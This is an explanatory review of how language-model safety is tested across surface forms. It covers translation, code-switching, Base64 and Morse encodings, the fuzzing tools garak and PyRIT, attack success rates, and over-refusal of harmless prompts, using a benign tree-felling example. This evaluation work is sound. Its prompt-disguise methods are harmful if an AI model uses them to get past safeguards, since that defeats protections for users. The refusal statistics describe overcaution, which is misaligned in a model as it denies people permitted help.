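# Composable prompt transformations and fuzzing tools in language model safety testing: how well they sample the ways a harmful request can be put

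## What is a surface form, and why does a safety test need more than one?

Developers train the large language models they release to decline some requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon, and evaluators check whether the training worked. Evaluators commonly use a benchmark, a fixed list of requests that every model receives in the same words. But users write in other languages, misspell, rephrase, and sometimes disguise a request on purpose. Tools such as garak (from NVIDIA), PyRIT (from Microsoft) and h4rm3l (a research system from Stanford University) imitate some of this variety by automatically producing many versions of each request.

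### Intent and surface form

The surface form of a request is the exact string that reaches the model. The intent of the request is what the sender wants. One intent has many surface forms, as a harmless request from PyRIT's documentation illustrates.

| Form | The string that reaches the model |
|---|---|
| Plain English | Tell me how to cut down a tree |
| Paraphrase | What is the right way to fell a tree? |
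| Translation (Spanish) | Dime cómo talar un árbol |
| Code-switching (two languages in one sentence) | Tell me how to cut down un árbol |
| Base64 | VGVsbCBtZSBob3cgdG8gY3V0IGRvd24gYSB0cmVl |
| Misspelling | Tel me how to cutt down a treee |

Base64 is a standard way of writing data with letters, digits and a few symbols. It uses no key, so anyone who recognises the scheme can reverse it.

A transformation is a function that takes a prompt and returns another prompt meant to ask for the same thing. It can fail, as with "Was the tree hard to cut down?", which shares most of its words with the original but asks for something else. Evaluators call keeping the same request intent preservation, and without it a test measures the model's reaction to a different request. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful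 requests to five models in five forms each, and had another language model rate whether every variant kept the original's intent.

Most benchmarks state each request only once, usually in plain English. That wording is the canonical prompt, and the request from which a tester makes variants is the seed request. The canonical prompt is a single sample from all the ways of asking, and the benchmark's writer picked it rather than drawing it at random. One sample can't show how much a model's replies vary with wording. Because models choose their words partly at random, sending the same prompt again shows only how much the replies vary when the wording is fixed, which is a separate source of uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues measured both, and in all five models they found requests that the model handled safely in canonical form and unsafely in some other form.

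### What a never-do benchmark can claim

How much a missed form matters depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Some tests, which we can call "never-do benchmarks", cover behaviour that should never occur, so even a single failure counts. An early example, *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023), contains 100 English prompts that a model should refuse in nearly every application. They cover five areas, including self-harm, fraud and child abuse. Of the 15 models tested, all from 2023 or earlier, Claude 2.1 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave no unsafe replies, while Dolly v2 without safety instructions replied unsafely to 69% of the prompts.

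Vidgen and colleagues warn that a result of 0% indicates only that the test found no risk, not that the model has none. They also could not tell whether phrasing mattered, because each of their 100 prompts made a different request and no request appeared in two wordings.

Newer models still fail some tests of this kind, even with prompts in canonical form. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports failure rates from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4, averaged over three runs. Three of its prompts produced unacceptable replies from all seven models in at least two of the three runs. A 2.3% failure rate is an excellent score for ranking models, but it already refutes a claim that the model never gives an unacceptable reply, even before anyone rewords the prompts.

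In ordinary capability testing, each question has a correct answer, and an evaluator who worries about wording can average a model's accuracy over several phrasings. A few misses barely change the average, which is acceptable in that setting. Harmful requests are different, because a user who gets a harmful answer in Spanish has it even if the model would have refused in English. Zhou and colleagues therefore look at the union of failures across forms. The union rate is the share of seed requests that produce a failure under at least one of the forms tried.

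The two figures can differ widely. Suppose a test puts each of ten requests in five forms, and the model fails on each request in exactly one form, with two failures per form. The failure rate is then 20% for each form and 20% on average, but the union rate is 100% because the model handles no request safely in all five forms. Real failures overlap more than this, so the gap is smaller in practice.

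Averages also hide where failures are concentrated. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a test with three replies per prompt in which the observed failure rate averaged about 14.4%, but 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures. All the observed failures came from the other 18.3%. The models would have looked much safer to a tester who happened to pick other prompts.

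### Fuzzing, and what carries over to language models

Software testers faced a similar problem decades ago. A program may accept more inputs than anyone can list, and its author often didn't anticipate the input that breaks it. Testers responded with fuzzing, a term that dates from 1990 and at first meant feeding a program a stream of random characters. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines it as running a program on inputs drawn from a space that extends beyond its expected inputs.

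Many fuzzers begin with a seed, a well-formed input such as a valid music file. The fuzzer mutates the seed by flipping some bits, deleting a block, or splicing in a piece of another file. It then runs the program on the result, and an oracle checks whether the run violated a rule. If the run revealed something new, the fuzzer may keep the mutated file as another seed, and the loop starts again. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) describes much the same core steps of choosing, mutating, evaluating and keeping what is interesting. Seeds matter because random bytes hardly ever form a valid music file, so the player would reject them before its deeper code ran.

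People outside software testing tend to overlook the oracle, the procedure that tells correct from incorrect behaviour. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, observes that researchers have automated it far less well than the production of inputs. Fuzzing largely avoids this difficulty by watching for crashes. A crash is a fault on almost any input, so the fuzzer needs no information about what the program is for. This oracle seldom raises a false alarm, but it does miss some faults. Manès and colleagues give the example of a memory error that overwrites a pointer with another valid address. The program runs to its end and returns a wrong result, and the fuzzer doesn't detect the error.

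Each part of fuzzing has a counterpart in language model testing. The seed file becomes a seed request, the mutation becomes a transformation, and the execution becomes a call to the model. The oracle becomes a judge, which decides whether a response is a failure and can be a string match, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) draw this comparison for their tool's "buffs", the components that alter prompts before sending them.

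The analogy with software fuzzing is weaker when it comes to detecting failures. A model doesn't crash when it gives a harmful answer. It returns fluent text, as it does when the answer is harmless, so somebody has to judge that text against the request. Derczynski and colleagues call the detection of such failures an open problem, and point out that what counts as a failure in one setting may be unobjectionable in another. Intent also makes detection harder, because a reply to a garbled prompt is a failure only if it supplies what the seed request was for, whereas a crash is a failure whatever the mutated file was supposed to contain. Judges sometimes flag harmless replies and miss harmful ones, and these errors affect every count of failures.

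The other weak point is coverage. Many modern fuzzers record which parts of a program's code each input reaches and favour inputs that reach new parts. According to *Mutation Analysis* (2022), most papers on fuzzing also measure effectiveness by code coverage. The measure is imperfect, but it can show, for example, that a third of the program has never run. It doesn't work for prompts, because a language model carries out much the same arithmetic on a poem as on a request for malware, and researchers have not agreed on a substitute. A tester who has sent ten thousand variants therefore has no accepted way to state what portion of the possible phrasings, languages and encodings they represent.

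### Attack success rate

What testers report instead is usually the attack success rate. The name comes from security research, where a transformed request is an "attack" even if it is only a translation. Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *H4RM3L*, define it for a transformation *p* as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{I}}\; H\big(x, \mathrm{LM}(p(x))\big)$$

In the formula, *x* is a request drawn from 𝓘, a distribution over the harmful requests of interest. The transformation *p* turns it into *p(x)*, for example its Base64 version. LM is the model under test, and LM(*p(x)*) is its response to the transformed prompt. The judge *H* returns 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. 𝔼 is the expectation, which averages these scores over requests, weighted by how likely each request is under 𝓘. With a finite list of requests, the tester estimates this average as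 the fraction that draw a harmful response, so 12 out of 100 encoded requests would give 0.12. When *p* leaves the request unchanged, the formula gives the failure rate on canonical prompts.

The judge receives the original request *x*, not the transformed one, because the reply must be harmful in relation to what the sender wanted. Doumbouya and colleagues sort responses into refusals, harmful answers that are clearly on topic, and everything else. Only the on-topic harmful answers count as 1, so a model that misinterprets an encoded prompt and responds with something unrelated is scored as safe.

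Two attack success rates are comparable only if the choices behind them match, and those choices often differ. One choice is the list used to represent 𝓘. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) inspected ten prompts about political activities that an earlier study had classed as forbidden. They judged that only one would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

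Researchers also choose how many tries each request gets. The formula assumes one response per request, but many studies count a request as a success if any of several responses is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which one method scored 0.89 with 392 responses per request to pick from, while its rival scored 0.31 with only one. Suppose a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response on each try. The chance of at least one in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The scores of 0.89 and 0.31 therefore measure different things, and the gap between them may not reflect the merits of the methods.

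In their own test on Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, they sent 160 untransformed prompts 50 times each at a high randomness setting. They obtained a success rate of 0.83, against 0.31 in the earlier study, which had taken one response per prompt and used a similar but not identical judge. A score that counts a request as successful if any of its surface forms succeeds can be inflated in the same way, because testing five forms also means making five attempts. Careful testers therefore also report a noise floor, which is the share of new failures that appears when they just send the same string again.

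### Finding failures, estimating their rate, showing that there are none

Testers run these tools for three purposes, and evidence that is ample for one may be worthless for another.

One confirmed case is enough to show that a system can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues describe red teaming (attacking a system to expose its faults) as a kind of existence proof when testers use it this way. A harmful answer still counts as a failure even if the search was lopsided and the system refused a thousand other requests. But testers can learn little about how common failures are from the number they find in a lopsided search.

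To estimate a failure rate, testers need a stated population of requests and forms, a sample that represents it, a fixed number of tries and a judge with a measured error rate. Few safety scores meet all four conditions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. They recommend calling such a figure an "observed frequency" rather than a probability, because it describes resistance to the particular prompts tested.

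Estimating how often unsafe responses occur in real use requires weighting the refusal rate for each kind of request by how often people make that request. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, combining refusal rates of 97.8% on self-harm and 95.1% on hateful content with the prevalence of each in a collection of real conversations gave roughly 1 and 7 unsafe exposures per 100,000 queries, respectively. A rate meant to hold across surface forms would need similar weights for paraphrases, languages and encodings.

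A claim that a model never does something implies that failures are absent, which is the hardest thing for a test to show. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent random trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a rate of 3% and 100 trials, this is about 5%, so 100 clean replies cannot comfortably rule out a 3% failure rate. Larger samples lower the upper bound on the failure rate but never bring it to zero. When Zhou and colleagues re-sent 370 canonical prompts to two of their models, five times each, no new failure appeared in either, and the 95% confidence interval still ran up to 1.0%. The bound also applies only to the population that the tester sampled, so even a large number of clean replies to plain English prompts puts no limit on the failure rate in Spanish or Base64.

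## How much does a model's behaviour change when only the form of a request changes?

Zhou and colleagues sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms each, and no form made the models consistently more dangerous. Averaged over the models, 12.4% of requests drew an unsafe reply in the original English wording, compared with 7.9% to 12.5% in the other forms. But different forms often drew unsafe replies to different requests. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests drew a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in some other form, so a tester who used only the original wording would have missed these failures.

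### How the study made its five forms

The requests come from HarmBench and AdvBench, two public collections of things a model should refuse. The researchers removed duplicates and kept 100 requests on physical harm, 100 on cyber abuse, 100 on fraud and deception, and 70 on violent wrongdoing. They produced four variants of each request. In the table, the harmless tree request stands in for a harmful one.

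| Form | Method | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The benchmark's English wording | Tell me how to cut down a tree |
| Paraphrase | Google Translate turns the English into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back | Please tell me how to fell a tree |
| Chinese | Google Translate | 告诉我如何砍倒一棵树 |
| Code-switching | A program swaps English noun phrases for Chinese ones | Tell me how to cut down 一棵树 |
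| Indirect framing | A language model rewrites the request as an indirect or hypothetical question | How might someone go about cutting down a tree? |

For the paraphrases, the researchers accepted a back-translation only if its character similarity to the original was between 0.30 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. This filters out near-copies and sentences whose meaning has probably changed.

The researchers prepared all the variants before testing any model, because earlier studies had often asked the model under test to do the translating or rewording itself. A model that rewords badly may then look safe, and the tester can't separate its rewording skill from its safety. Another language model could write the variants, but models with safety training tend to refuse or soften a harmful request when asked to rephrase it, so the worst requests would drop out of the test or be weakened. Translation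 software doesn't refuse, and only the indirect framing needed a language model. The researchers wrote it with DeepSeek-V3, which is also one of the five models they tested.

The other four were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All received identical prompts at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick the most likely next word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether each reply declined the request and whether it contained harmful content that someone could use. Replies with such content counted as unsafe compliance. On a sample of replies, the judge's answers agreed closely with a human annotator's.

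### Failure rates for single forms

| Unsafe compliance (%) | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Code-switching | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 |

The researchers used McNemar's test to decide which of these differences exceed chance. The test compares the number of requests that changed from safe to unsafe with the number that changed from unsafe to safe, ignoring those with the same outcome in both forms. For GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, 24 requests became unsafe and 2 became safe, a net rise of 22 in 370, or 5.9 percentage points. Five models and four variants require 20 such tests, and a few would look significant by chance, so the researchers corrected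 for multiple testing. Six differences remained significant. The only increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, and the five decreases included DeepSeek-V3 under indirect framing and Gemini 2.5 Pro under code-switching.

These figures are hard to reconcile with earlier work on older models, which suggested that translating a request or mixing languages reliably gets past a model's safeguards. They don't show that the forms are equivalent, because the tests had little statistical power. The median number of flipped requests was 26. With 26 flips, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if they split about 20 to 6, a change of nearly four percentage points in the failure rate. Correcting for multiple testing lowers that chance further.

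Some of the decreases may also have little to do with safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often in Chinese than in English (58.6% of requests against 71.4%), yet its unsafe compliance fell by half. If no reply was labelled both a refusal and unsafe compliance, the share labelled neither rose from about 14% to 34%. Chinese would therefore seem more dangerous than English for this model to a tester who counted refusals, but safer to one who counted harmful answers. The study stopped every reply at 256 tokens (word fragments, so perhaps two hundred English words), and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may have cut off some long answers before the harmful part.

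The judge rated only 82.4% of indirectly framed requests as keeping the original intent, compared with 92% to 94% for the other variants. Some indirect requests had turned into abstract questions, and a harmless answer to an abstract question isn't evidence that the model is robust.

### Failures across all five forms

The study's main result concerns the union rate across the five forms. The "if independent" column in the table below is computed from the single-form rates above.

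| Model | Original (%) | Worst single form (%) | Union (%) | Union if independent (%) | Safe in original, unsafe elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 37 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 26 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 53 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 42 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 58 | 6.2 |

For both GPT-4o models, the union is more than double the canonical rate. In every model it also exceeds the rate for the worst single form, by 3.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 12.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the 95% confidence intervals for this gap exclude zero. However, a union can never be smaller than its largest member, so a gap above zero means only that at least one request failed in another form but not in the worst one. The size of the gap is more informative, and it varies a lot between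 models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate depends heavily on how the results are summarised. It is 14.9% for the canonical prompt but 10.2% when averaged over all five forms, because three of the four variants drew far fewer unsafe replies than the original. Counting every request that drew an unsafe reply in at least one form raises the rate to 27.8%. An evaluator who reported only the mean would conclude that testing only the canonical prompt overstates the danger, although 13.0% of requests were unsafe only in a variant.

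How much do the forms overlap? If failures in one form had nothing to do with failures in another, the chance that a request survives all five would be the product of the five separate chances. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this gives

$$1 - (0.851 \times 0.857 \times 0.922 \times 0.935 \times 0.927) \approx 0.42$$

so the union would be about 42%. If instead every failure under a variant were also a failure under the original, the union would be 14.9%. The observed 27.8% lies about halfway between. In the other four models the union sits much closer to the bottom of its range, between 13% and 29% of the way up. The forms therefore overlap heavily without being redundant, and a new form mostly finds requests that an earlier one had already found.

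Zhou and colleagues also use this comparison to argue that their result isn't just the effect of trying five times, since five independent tries would have produced a far higher union. The argument doesn't quite work, because the formula treats all requests as equally likely to fail, whereas in practice some are borderline and many never fail. If a tester sent the same prompts five times and the replies varied at random, the failures would cluster on the borderline requests, and the union would again fall below the formula's figure. Ruling out chance would require resending the prompts unchanged and counting the failures.

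### Sending the same prompt again

To measure the noise floor, the researchers repeated identical prompts to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. It never did for either model, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated replies differed in wording even at temperature 0. The new failures in these two models, 9.2% and 6.2% of requests, are thus very probably due to the change of form. The researchers did not measure a floor for the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the largest gap. They also repeated only canonical prompts, so the floor would not show whether replies to an odd mixture of Chinese and English are less steady than replies to plain English.

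In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found far more variation at the same setting. Larsen sent 876 prompts from the same two collections to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label from seed to seed at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did so at temperature 1.

Several differences between the studies help explain the contrast with a noise floor of zero. Larsen used three labels (refusal, partial answer, full answer) and counted every change among them, while the noise floor counts only changes from safe to unsafe. Randomness in the judge also caused some of the variation. Of the 81 prompts on which Qwen 2.5's label changed at temperature 0, at least 9 had five identical replies that the judge labelled differently. Larsen's set also included 112 requests about copyrighted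 text, a category the five-form study lacks, and 89% of these were unstable across the full range of settings. An evaluator therefore can't use a noise floor from a study with a different model, prompts, settings or judge.

Repeating a prompt many times can also be a safety test. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, took the idea from reliability engineering, where testers run a component under stress until it fails. The test used four models and 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. With three replies per prompt at temperature 0, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B had similar safety scores, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 replies per prompt at the same temperature, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%.

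Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were incoherent replies, and most of Gemma's were replies that avoided the harmful request without explicitly declining it. Harmful content appeared in 1.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies and 5.4% of Gemma's. On the paper's own scoring scale, the labels from the 100-reply test give the two models scores of about 0.92 and 0.88, well below their three-reply scores. Collecting more replies makes an average more precise but does not systematically raise or lower it, and chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. The two stages therefore probably differed in something besides the number of replies, perhaps in how they were scored.

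Repeated sampling does reliably expose individual prompts that fail only occasionally. In all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower with repeated sampling than with three replies. The union effect therefore also appears when the wording is held fixed.

### Harmless requests and unstable refusals

Changing the form of a request could weaken a model's safety specifically, or it could make the model's behaviour less predictable in general. To tell these apart, Zhou and colleagues ran the same procedure on 250 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. They counted the requests that a model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one variant. This happened with 6.0% of requests for both GPT-4o models, 10.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18.0% for DeepSeek-V3. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3,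 new refusals of harmless requests were more common than new unsafe answers to harmful ones.

This suggests that rewording unsettles decisions in both directions. But the harmful and harmless prompts deal with different topics, and one set may contain more borderline cases than the other. A firmer test would use matched pairs, such as how to fell a tree in one's own garden and how to fell a neighbour's without permission. The study also doesn't measure how often decisions on harmless prompts change when the wording stays the same, and refusals of such prompts are known to be inconsistent. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took benign and controversial prompts that a model had refused once and sent each of them four more times unchanged. The six models, which included Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all ran at their providers'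 default settings. Between 1.9% and 15.0% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, drew a mixture of refusals and non-refusals. The share would probably be smaller at temperature 0, but some of the new refusals on XSTest could still be due to chance.

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) provides a larger collection of harmless paraphrases. Its dataset, ParaGuard, starts from 2,000 harmless prompts that look somewhat risky and adds five paraphrases of each. Automatic filters discard paraphrases that stray too far in meaning, copy the original too closely or fall outside a set range of apparent risk, which leaves about 10,000 prompts. The meaning filter is rather loose because it requires a similarity of only 0.60 between numerical summaries of the two sentences, so "Was the tree hard to cut down?" might well pass as a paraphrase of a request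 for instructions.

Anonto and colleagues examined whether a model that refuses a harmless prompt also accepts similar ones. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They then scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and its accepted neighbours. The score is based on differences in the model's representation of the words, in the probabilities it assigned to them and in how predictable the whole prompt was to the model. The "confusion rate" is the share of refused prompts whose average score is at least 0.75.

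| Model | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Confusion rate among refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2 | 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| o3 | 8.2 | 29.7 |

Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, yet their confusion rates differ by a factor of about 100. The paper concludes that two models can refuse equally often and still differ greatly in how consistently they do it. That is plausible, but the confusion rate exaggerates the difference. Mistral's average score is 0.737 and Qwen's is 0.670, and individual prompts typically score within about 0.04 of their model's average. The cut-off used for the rates, 0.75, is close to the middle of Mistral's scores and above nearly all of Qwen's, so a modest difference in average scores produces a much larger difference in rates.

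It is also unclear whether a higher score means a worse contradiction. The score rises as the model processes the refused prompt and its accepted neighbours more differently, but the most troubling case would be two prompts that it processes almost identically, yet accepts one and refuses the other. The neighbours can come from anywhere in the dataset, so they need not be paraphrases of the same request. The paper doesn't report the share of the 2,000 groups in which a model accepted some phrasings and refused others, which would have been simpler and easier to interpret. The labels are also crude, since any reply containing a phrase such as "sorry" or "can't" counted as a refusal.

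The five-form study contains a comparable figure, though for harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.6% of them in some forms but not in others. The share was 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3, and between 15% and 18% for the two GPT-4o models. These shares are larger than the shares of new unsafe answers because a reply that doesn't refuse may still contain nothing harmful.

### Other languages, other tools and newer models

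Three of the four variants were made using Google Translate, and two of those involve Chinese. Variants with a common origin may share quirks, which would make their failures overlap more than those of unrelated rewordings. When Zhou and colleagues left out indirect framing, the union rate still exceeded the canonical rate in every model, and for DeepSeek-V3 it fell only from 25.1% to 24.9%. Indirect framing alone added between 1.1 and 4.6 points of new failures. So both indirect framing and the other variants contribute, but five forms produced in such similar ways are weak evidence of how models respond to Arabic, spelling mistakes or Base64.

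Changes of meaning don't seem to explain the result either. When the researchers kept only variants that the judge rated as preserving intent, the union for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell slightly, from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the unions for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 stayed the same. But the same judge rated both intent and harm, so misreading a request could affect both ratings. The researchers want a second judge to repeat the intent ratings.

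The study probably underestimates failure rates in ordinary use because of its 256-token limit and its temperature setting of 0. Many people use models at higher temperatures, where randomness causes additional failures. The study also covers only single messages, so it doesn't test what happens when a user rephrases a request after a refusal.

All five models are older than the leading systems of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a replication of the five-form design on newer ones. The rates for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 are a poor guide to how often, if at all, the newest commercial models would give an unsafe answer to a harmful request in one form after refusing it in another. There is some evidence that wording still matters to recent models, at least for harmless requests. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models, several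 of them from the recent Qwen3.5 family, on harmless prompts the models had refused. Replacing one important word with a synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word lowered them by at most 2 points.

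## How do garak and PyRIT make many prompts from one?

Zhou and colleagues built their own pipeline to put each request in five forms. An evaluator who wants variants without building a pipeline can use garak or PyRIT, two free Python packages. Both pass a request through much the same stages but name them differently.

| Stage | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Prompt inside a probe | Seed, or objective |
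| Change to the request | Buff | Request converter |
| System under test | Generator | Target |
| Change to the reply | The buff's "untransform" step | Response converter |
| Verdict | Detector | Scorer |

The tools differ mainly in where the request comes from. garak has a library of probes. Each probe tests for one kind of failure, such as writing malware or repeating training data, and has its own prompts. A PyRIT user usually starts with an objective, a sentence stating what they want from the model, and then chooses how to disguise or reword it.

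### One request through garak

garak's developers took Nmap as their model, a program that explores a network by sending packets to machines and analysing what comes back. garak sends prompts instead of packets. No real probe asks about trees, but suppose that one contained the request "Tell me how to cut down a tree". garak stores the prompt in a record called an attempt, which later also holds the replies and their scores.

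If the tester has switched on a buff, it receives the probe's list of attempts. Derczynski and colleagues write that the buff returns one or more alternatives for each attempt, which may differ from the original in wording, model settings, or both. The lowercase buff would return "tell me how to cut down a tree", and the Base64 buff would return a string of apparently random characters. A buff that changed only the temperature would return the same string, adding an attempt but no new surface form.

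The generator then passes the prompt to the system under test. A generator is any object that returns text when given text, such as a commercial model, a model on the tester's own computer or an ordinary Python function. Despite its name, it doesn't generate variants of the prompt. One or more detectors score each reply from 0 to 1, and by default garak counts a score of 0.5 or more as a hit, meaning the model failed.

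Translated prompts need an extra step because a detector that looks for English keywords doesn't work on a reply in another language. The base class for buffs in garak therefore has an optional "untransform" step, which changes the attempt after the reply arrives. The same class includes advice to store the identity of the original attempt with each variant, but leaves this to developers. Without that record, the log doesn't show which variants came from the same request, so nobody can compute a union rate.

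Each garak run produces a log with a record for each prompt, a second log of only the failures, and a summary web page. When the summary groups several probes, it shows the group's lowest score by default. garak's developers advise against using means or medians there because they hide too much.

The summary also gives a 95% confidence interval for each attack success rate. garak computes it by bootstrapping, which means drawing random samples from the run's results 10,000 times and seeing how much the rate varies. Even a narrow interval doesn't account for phrasings that the run didn't include.

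### Buffs, and probes that transform their own prompts

garak documents only six buffs. For encodings, garak offers Base64 and CharCode, which writes each character as a number. garak has two paraphrasing buffs, each of which runs a small language model, and both work only in English. The buff for low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) sends prompts to DeepL, a commercial translation service, so garak needs the tester's DeepL key to run it. The last one, in garak, converts prompts to lower case.

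garak implements Morse code and Braille as separate probes. Its encoding module contains about 20 such probes, each with a different scheme. They don't encode the requests of other probes. Each encodes text from its own stock of payloads, which by default includes slurs and fragments of malicious web code, and asks the model to decode and repeat it. Repeating a decoded slur is a different behaviour from answering an encoded request, so scores from these probes need careful interpretation.

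Because of this arrangement, a default scan covers very few combinations of the two parts of the catalogue, though each part is large. The malware probe sends its requests as its author worded them, and the Morse probe sends slurs and web code in Morse, but no probe sends a request for malware in Morse. Switching on buffs helps only a little, because garak has no Morse buff.

### One request through PyRIT

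In an example from *Converters*, a page of Microsoft's PyRIT documentation, the tree request passes through two converters in turn. VariationConverter asks a language model (GPT-4o here) to reword the request, which in Microsoft's run gave "Can you explain the steps to fell a tree?" StringJoinConverter then puts a dash between the letters of each word, giving a string that begins "C-a-n y-o-u".

The rewording kept only "to", "a" and "tree" from the original sentence, and the dashes then changed the look of every word longer than one letter. The run's record contains both the original and the converted prompt.

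The order of the two converters matters, as Microsoft points out. If the dashes were added first, the language model would have to produce a variation of "t-e-l-l m-e h-o-w" and so on. It might put the letters back together and return an ordinary paraphrase, in which case the chain would achieve no more than the paraphrasing converter alone. It might also keep the dashes or misread the request.

Some pairs of converters give the same result in either order. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet and leaves punctuation alone, so the dashes can be added before or after it with the same result. Base64 encodes dashes along with letters, so the order changes the output. An evaluator who reports a chain therefore has to give the order of the converters as well as their names, and the number of possible chains grows quickly with their length.

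The target in this example only prints the prompt. Microsoft includes this target for testers who have to paste prompts by hand into a system their software can't reach. PyRIT reported the outcome as "undetermined" because the example has no scorer. PyRIT can produce variants without scoring anything, and whoever runs it has to choose the scorer.

Response converters transform the model's reply rather than the prompt. In Microsoft's second example, a request converter translates "What is the capital of France?" into French, the model answers in French, and a response converter translates the answer back into English. Testers can also use response converters to decode an encoded reply or tidy up its text before anyone reads it. The round trip in Microsoft's example takes three model calls, while a plain English prompt needs one, and a mistake in either translation can look like a change in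 the model's behaviour.

### Fixed rules, random changes and language models

Microsoft's converter table for PyRIT 0.14.0, generated in May 2026, has 82 entries. Of these, 63 turn text into text. The other 19 deal with sound, images, video and documents, for example by reading a prompt aloud, putting it in a PDF or rotating a picture.

The table gives only each converter's name and the kinds of data it takes and returns. The text converters fall into three groups by how they work, and the group determines how easily someone else can repeat a test, how much the test costs and how many variants the converter can produce.

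| How it works | Examples | Result when run again | Cost per variant | Variants of one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Base64, ROT13, Morse, Braille | The same string | Almost nothing | One for each setting |
| Random change | Random capital letters, swapped characters | Usually a different string | Almost nothing | Often millions, all much alike |
| Language model | Variation, translation, tone, tense | Often a different string | At least one model call | No fixed limit |

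Roughly 40 of the 63 converters follow a fixed rule, and about a dozen belong to each of the other groups. The groups overlap because some converters change group depending on their settings, and a few, such as RandomTranslationConverter, combine a random choice with a language model.

Converters that follow a fixed rule are the easiest to repeat, because anyone with the same version of the software can recreate the test set from a list of requests and settings. But a repeatable conversion can still destroy the meaning of the request. Microsoft's FirstLetterConverter reduces the tree request to "t m h t c d a t", and it would produce the same letters from "Tell me how to cook dinner at ten". The letters don't identify which request was sent, so a refusal or a harmless reply doesn't show how the model handles the original request.

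Random converters can produce huge numbers of strings with little variety. In Microsoft's example, RandomCapitalLettersConverter, set to 25%, returned "tell me HOw tO cut down a tree". The request has 23 letters, each of which can be a capital or not, so there are 2²³, or about 8.4 million, ways of writing it, all with the same eight words in the same order. A report that a model withstood a million variants of a request could therefore be true even if the variants differed only in capitalization.

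A language model can change the words, the sentence structure and the language, so its output comes closest to the variety of human phrasing. It is also the slowest option and the hardest to repeat. Microsoft's run with the tree request took 3.46 seconds, probably spent mostly on the rewording, since the target only printed text. At that speed, making 10,000 variants one after another would take nearly ten hours, while a computer can produce 10,000 Base64 strings in well under a second. A provider may also update or withdraw the model, and then nobody can regenerate the same variants from the converter's name, so testers should archive the actual strings. They should also check them for refusals and softened requests, the problem that led Zhou and colleagues to prefer translation software.

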